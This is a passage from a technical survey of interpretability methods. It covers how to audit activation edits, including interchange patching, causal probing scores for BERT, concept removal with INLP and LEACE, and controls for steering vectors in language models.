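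The check measures the size of an effect, so an edit with the wrong direction can pass. In the table, the direction (2, 1) has exactly the same effect as the whole state when the source is about several women, even though the direction is mostly gender. When the source is about one woman, the direction still raises the number by 1.6 and makes the verb plural, while the whole state has no effect. An auditor therefore needs some pairs that differ only in the suspected confounding property. The illusory direction in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues also has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the check.

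A good direction can also have a larger effect than the whole-state reference. The residual-stream direction for the order of names reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, yet the other tests supported the direction. The excess is a reason not to treat the larger reduction as stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

The reference can miss effects because Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the network's internal state only at the last token of each sentence part, for one or two parts at a time. If the network uses information spread over several earlier tokens or over three or more parts, the reference may be too low, and a learned edit could seem to exceed what the network does.

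Whole-state patching also doesn't suit edits that should change one variable and keep the others. In the addition task, copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would tend to bring over the answer 29, while the carry hypothesis predicts 81. The control that changed the answer by other amounts is more useful for this task. Steering and erasure have no source run to copy from, so they need a different reference, which Tanyel and Ayvaz leave to future work.

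## Measuring completeness and side effects across edit classes

An auditor can measure whether an edit changed the property it targets and whether it changed anything else, even without a source run to copy from. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared linear and nonlinear edits to BERT on both measures.

### Validation probes and the three scores

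The test sentences lack a verb, as in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the edits target the number of the subject (singular or plural). They should not change the number of "keys", the noun just before the gap.

To see what an edit did, the team used validation probes, which are classifiers trained on unedited states and applied to edited ones. The team trained these probes on different sentences from those used to make the edits, and balanced the sentences so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. Otherwise, a probe for one noun's number could partly rely on the other's, and an edit to one would seem to change both.

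Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended result. If an edit should make the subject plural, its completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". If it should remove the number altogether, the intended result is an even split, and completeness is

$$1 - 2\,\lvert p - \tfrac12 \rvert$$

where $p$ is the probability of "plural". If the probe still gives 90% to one value, completeness is 0.2.

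Edit selectivity measures how little an edit changes the prediction of the probe for the other noun. It is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the largest possible change. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. (The selectivity of a probe on a control task is a different quantity.) Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity reliability. It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has low reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

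### AlterRep and gradient-based edits

Two of the six edits, INLP and R-LACE, delete directions that a linear classifier can use. The other four are counterfactual edits, which replace the property's value instead of removing it.

AlterRep, from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, starts from the perpendicular directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that INLP finds. INLP would delete the state's components along them. AlterRep gives all of these components the sign of the wanted value:

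$$h_N + \alpha \sum_i \lvert w_i^\top h\rvert\, w_i$$

Here $h_N$ is the state with its components along these directions removed, and a minus sign before the sum gives the opposite value. With $\alpha = 1$, a component with the wrong sign flips and one with the right sign doesn't change. Ravfogel and colleagues used 8 directions and $\alpha = 4$, so components of −1 and 1 would both become 4. The absolute values make the edit non-affine, but it is still easy to audit because it follows one of at most 256 affine rules, depending on the signs of the 8 components, and the displacement always stays within the span of the 8 directions.

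The nonlinear edits follow the gradient of a trained probe, as in the first Othello experiment. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, had already moved BERT's activations towards a chosen reading of a sentence this way. Canby and colleagues used three such attacks on MLP probes, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far any coordinate may move. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every coordinate by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours the new value. With BERT's 768 coordinates and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.112, the displacement is about 3.1 long, but its direction depends on the state. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

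### The comparison by layer

The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each edit at its most reliable strength.

| Edit | Kind | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear probes, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | MLP probe, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | MLP probe, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | MLP probe, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
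| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on behaviour. Before the edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time across most edit strengths. The gradient attacks could do as much damage only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting.

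All three gradient attacks were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 had the best balance of any edit at any layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number more linearly near the output, where a linear layer has to use it. Linear validation probes ranked the edits in the same order at every layer, so the gradient attacks' advantage in earlier layers probably didn't arise because the main validation probes were MLPs, like the probes that guided the attacks.

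The low selectivity of the gradient attacks in the final layer is harder to interpret. FGSM moves all 768 coordinates by the same amount, including those that have little to do with the subject's number, while AlterRep moves the state along a few directions. Part of the damage may therefore come from the limit on each coordinate rather than from the nonlinear probe. The comparison doesn't include a gradient attack through a linear probe, which would help separate the two causes. It also covers only one model and one task, with one property to change and one to preserve. Canby and colleagues left larger models to later work.

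### Probes that never saw an edited state

The validation probes stay frozen, so they may be unreliable on edited states. Suppose one coordinate, $x$, is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. Setting $x$ to 5 in every sentence removes all information about grammatical number from the coordinate, but the probe becomes almost certain that every subject is plural, so completeness is about 0.0001. If an edit instead divides $x$ by 200, the probe gives "plural" a probability of 49.5% for singular subjects and 50.5% for plural ones. Completeness is then 0.99, even though a new probe could still tell every singular from every plural.

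A new probe is the right test when the goal is to hide the property, as Elazar and Goldberg showed with their adversaries. Canby and colleagues instead want to know what the model itself will do. They argue that a frozen probe is a better stand-in for the model's later layers, because those layers are frozen too.

They also suggest a reason why removal scored so badly. A sentence about "the boy" has a natural counterpart about "the boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number, so after a removal the validation probe has to classify a state unlike any it was trained on. INLP and AlterRep used the same linear classifiers but scored 0.33 and 1.00 on completeness. This gap is weak evidence that INLP left the information in place.

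The counterfactual edits are less prone to this problem, but they can still have it. People developed gradient attacks to fool classifiers, and a state that fools one probe may fool another without resembling the state a natural plural produces. Comparing the probe's output with the model's helps here. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb can be "was" or "were", depending on how one reads the sentence. When Tucker and colleagues edited standard BERT's activations towards one reading, its predictions shifted in a way that suggests it uses sentence structure. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, probes could decode sentence structure well, but the edits gave no evidence that the model used it.

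### Activations that the network doesn't normally produce

An edit can mislead the model's later layers in the same way it can mislead a probe. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that even simple swaps can produce unnatural states. Suppose a class's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the right edge with the second coordinate of a state at the top gives a state $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. Such pairs exist for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In real models, mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and trained swaps all produced states further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

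The difference is harmless if nothing later in the model responds to it, as when the displacement lies along a disconnected direction. An unusual value is also harmless if the later layers use only its sign. But whether a displacement is harmless depends on the claim, because one that doesn't affect the final output can still change an intermediate layer and so matter for a claim about that layer.

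Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful case. A small network adds up three units,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and answers "A" if the sum is positive. The natural states of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates the first unit, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates the second. The natural states of class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, activate none. The difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network answers "A" as hoped. But it does so through the third unit, which is silent for all four natural states. The steering vector works without using the network's normal way of recognising class A.

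Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the third unit also raises the score of a class C. C can win only when a context value exceeds a threshold, which the edit lowers from 1.25 to 0.75. Tests that use only context values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

To keep edited states close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each swap, they averaged natural states that already had the variable values the swap should produce, and penalised the edited state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On a synthetic problem with ten classes, they applied the penalty only to the directions that matter for the task. This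 cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions then worked better on classes outside the training set.

They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The average can also be a poor target. In the ReLU example, the two natural A states average to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which leaves all three units inactive, so the network doesn't classify the average of class A as A. The penalty should work best when natural states with the same variable values form a single cluster.

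### Side effects on correlated features

An edit that stays close to natural states can also do damage if the probe behind it relies on the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones alone would give perfect accuracy.

Let a state have two coordinates, $c$ for a concept and $t$ for the model's task. The concept is present at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and absent at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The sign of $c$ is always enough to detect it. But the usual linear classifier for INLP, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that stays furthest from the nearest points. Using $c$ alone, the nearest points are at distance 1. Using $c + t$, every point is at distance 1.41, so the classifier prefers $c + t$. Deleting that direction gives

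$$(c, t) \;\mapsto\; \Big(\frac{c-t}{2},\; \frac{t-c}{2}\Big)$$

The output of a task classifier that used only the second coordinate didn't depend on the concept before, but now it does. LEACE would leave $t$ unchanged here because the class means differ only in $c$, but it usually can't when the concept and the task are correlated.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have made no difference. In one task, the classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every nonzero correlation they tried between the concept and the label. On a synthetic task, stopping INLP early left the classifier more dependent on the concept than before. A researcher relying on the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude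 that the original classifier used the concept.

### Random removal as a control

Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) in *Amnesic Probing*, relies on that inference. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They used two controls to check for other explanations. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they restored the property's true label and retrained the output layer to see whether the label alone made up for the loss.

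The main result of "Amnesic Probing" was that a model may not use a property that a probe can easily read from its activations. A linear probe found the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. Removing detailed part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing random directions lowered it to 56%.

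*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments to compare INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes the direction from each class's mean to the mean of the others. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy at predicting words after each removal and after deleting the same number of random directions. Without any edit, its accuracy is 94.1%.

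| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP passes the control for only one of the three properties, while the other two methods pass for all three. INLP's failures reflect the control as much as the method. For grammatical dependencies, INLP used 779 directions, but BERT's states have only 768 numbers, so deleting that many random directions leaves nothing. INLP's own directions presumably overlap, which would explain why some accuracy survived. The estimate of how much BERT depends on this property shrinks from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE.

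The controls for mean projection and LEACE have the opposite weakness. They delete at most 45 random directions, which may contain much less of the state's variation than the directions between class means, so a control can match the number of directions without matching the size of the edit. The second control, which restores the true label, is stronger evidence here. It gave an accuracy of about 97% for mean projection and LEACE on every property, but only 87% for INLP on dependencies, so INLP had removed something that the label couldn't replace.

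### Controls for steering vectors

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In their SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and steered predictions.

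One audit tested a difference-in-means vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect, and neither did any of 320 directions drawn from the subspace where activations vary most. But the random directions had 26% of the vector's effect on average, so comparing the vector only with the unedited model would have overstated how much of the effect was specific to its direction.

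For a third set of controls, the researchers tossed a coin to decide whether to swap the labels in each pair of wanted and unwanted examples, then rebuilt the vector. Four of 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector failed the strict threshold they had set in advance. But shuffling doesn't always destroy the direction. If every pair differed in exactly the same direction, each shuffled vector would, after rescaling, be the real vector or its exact opposite. In Qwen, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four with larger effects all had cosines above 0.8. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the vector. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines along with the test.

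The vector outperformed random directions, but the audit also shows that this establishes little. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, so many quite different directions would do nearly as well.

Some of steering's apparent success came from making the model oppose the user. Luo and colleagues wrote each of 64 facts into a pair of prompts, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering improved the answers to mistaken users in all four cases but worsened the answers to correct users in three of them.

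### How many steering effects survive

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a broader audit, using difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each vector's layer by its effect on the behaviour. Among the strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, Raj then chose the one with the largest effect. With these choices fixed, Raj tested each edit on new questions. An edit survived if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and the benchmark losses stayed within the limit, with statistical confidence in both.

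| Test | Audit | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Larger effect than random vectors of equal length | Raj | 105 of 109 |
| Larger effect than random vectors matched on unrelated prompts | Raj | 92 of 109 |
| Larger effect than vectors from shuffled labels | Raj | 79 of 109 |
| Behaviour changes, benchmark loss within 1 point | Raj | 9 of 24 |
| Behaviour changes, benchmark loss within 3 points | Raj | 40 of 55 |
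| Behaviour changes, benchmark loss within 5 points | Raj | 43 of 56 |
| Better accuracy on a new set of questions | Luo and colleagues | 0 of 3 |
| Helps mistaken users without harming correct ones | Luo and colleagues | 1 of 4 |

In the first three rows, a vector had to beat the 97.5th percentile of only 20 controls, so the counts are rough. They still show that the choice of control matters. Almost every vector beats a random vector of equal length, but more than a quarter fail to beat vectors made from shuffled labels. Some of those probably failed because the shuffled vectors kept the real direction.

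Under the 1-point limit, the selection rule selected no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and most of the other 24 edits failed on new data. The behaviour still changed as intended in 23 of the 24, so almost all the failures were on the benchmarks. Sample size partly explains these failures. An edit that corrects 2% of answers and spoils another 2% leaves average accuracy unchanged, but with 1,500 questions it would fail the test about half the time.

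Staying within the 3-point limit on three benchmarks doesn't protect other abilities. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems still fell by 10 points on average, although with only 64 problems the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The effect also didn't always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Vectors for and against sycophancy moved the models' written answers in the intended directions, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both increased it slightly.

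### Applying these tests to nonlinear edits

Both steering audits used fixed vectors, but many of their tests need only the edited model's outputs, so they work for any edit. These include new questions, benchmark limits, free text, and paired prompts with correct and mistaken users. Validation probes, distances from natural states, and Kumar and colleagues' test on a classifier that ignores the concept also apply unchanged. An auditor should use more varied inputs for a nonlinear edit, though, because its displacement on a benchmark question may be quite different from that on other prompts.

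Controls built from directions need a new design for nonlinear edits, which have no single direction to randomise. One option is to record the displacement for each input and apply the same random rotation to all of them. This preserves the displacements' lengths and the angles between them, changing only where they point. Matching on unrelated prompts still works if the edit has an adjustable strength. A nonlinear removal doesn't delete a fixed number of directions, so its random control has to match the size of the displacement or its effect on unrelated outputs.

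A trained network can memorise shuffled labels and learn a separate change to the activations for each training prompt, whereas shuffling only changes how a steering vector's examples are averaged. The auditor therefore has to retrain the network on shuffled labels and measure its effect on both the training prompts and new ones. The effect on the training prompts shows how much the edit can fit by itself, as a control task does for a probe.

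Luo and colleagues also check an edit by reversing it, but a good nonlinear edit can fail this check. In the one-dimensional kernel example, with targets at −2 and 2, the edit moves a state from 0.5 to 2. The reversed edit moves the same state to −1, which is 1 away from the nearest target, down from 1.5 at the start. Both versions would promote the wanted behaviour, so an auditor who expected opposite effects would reject an edit that works.
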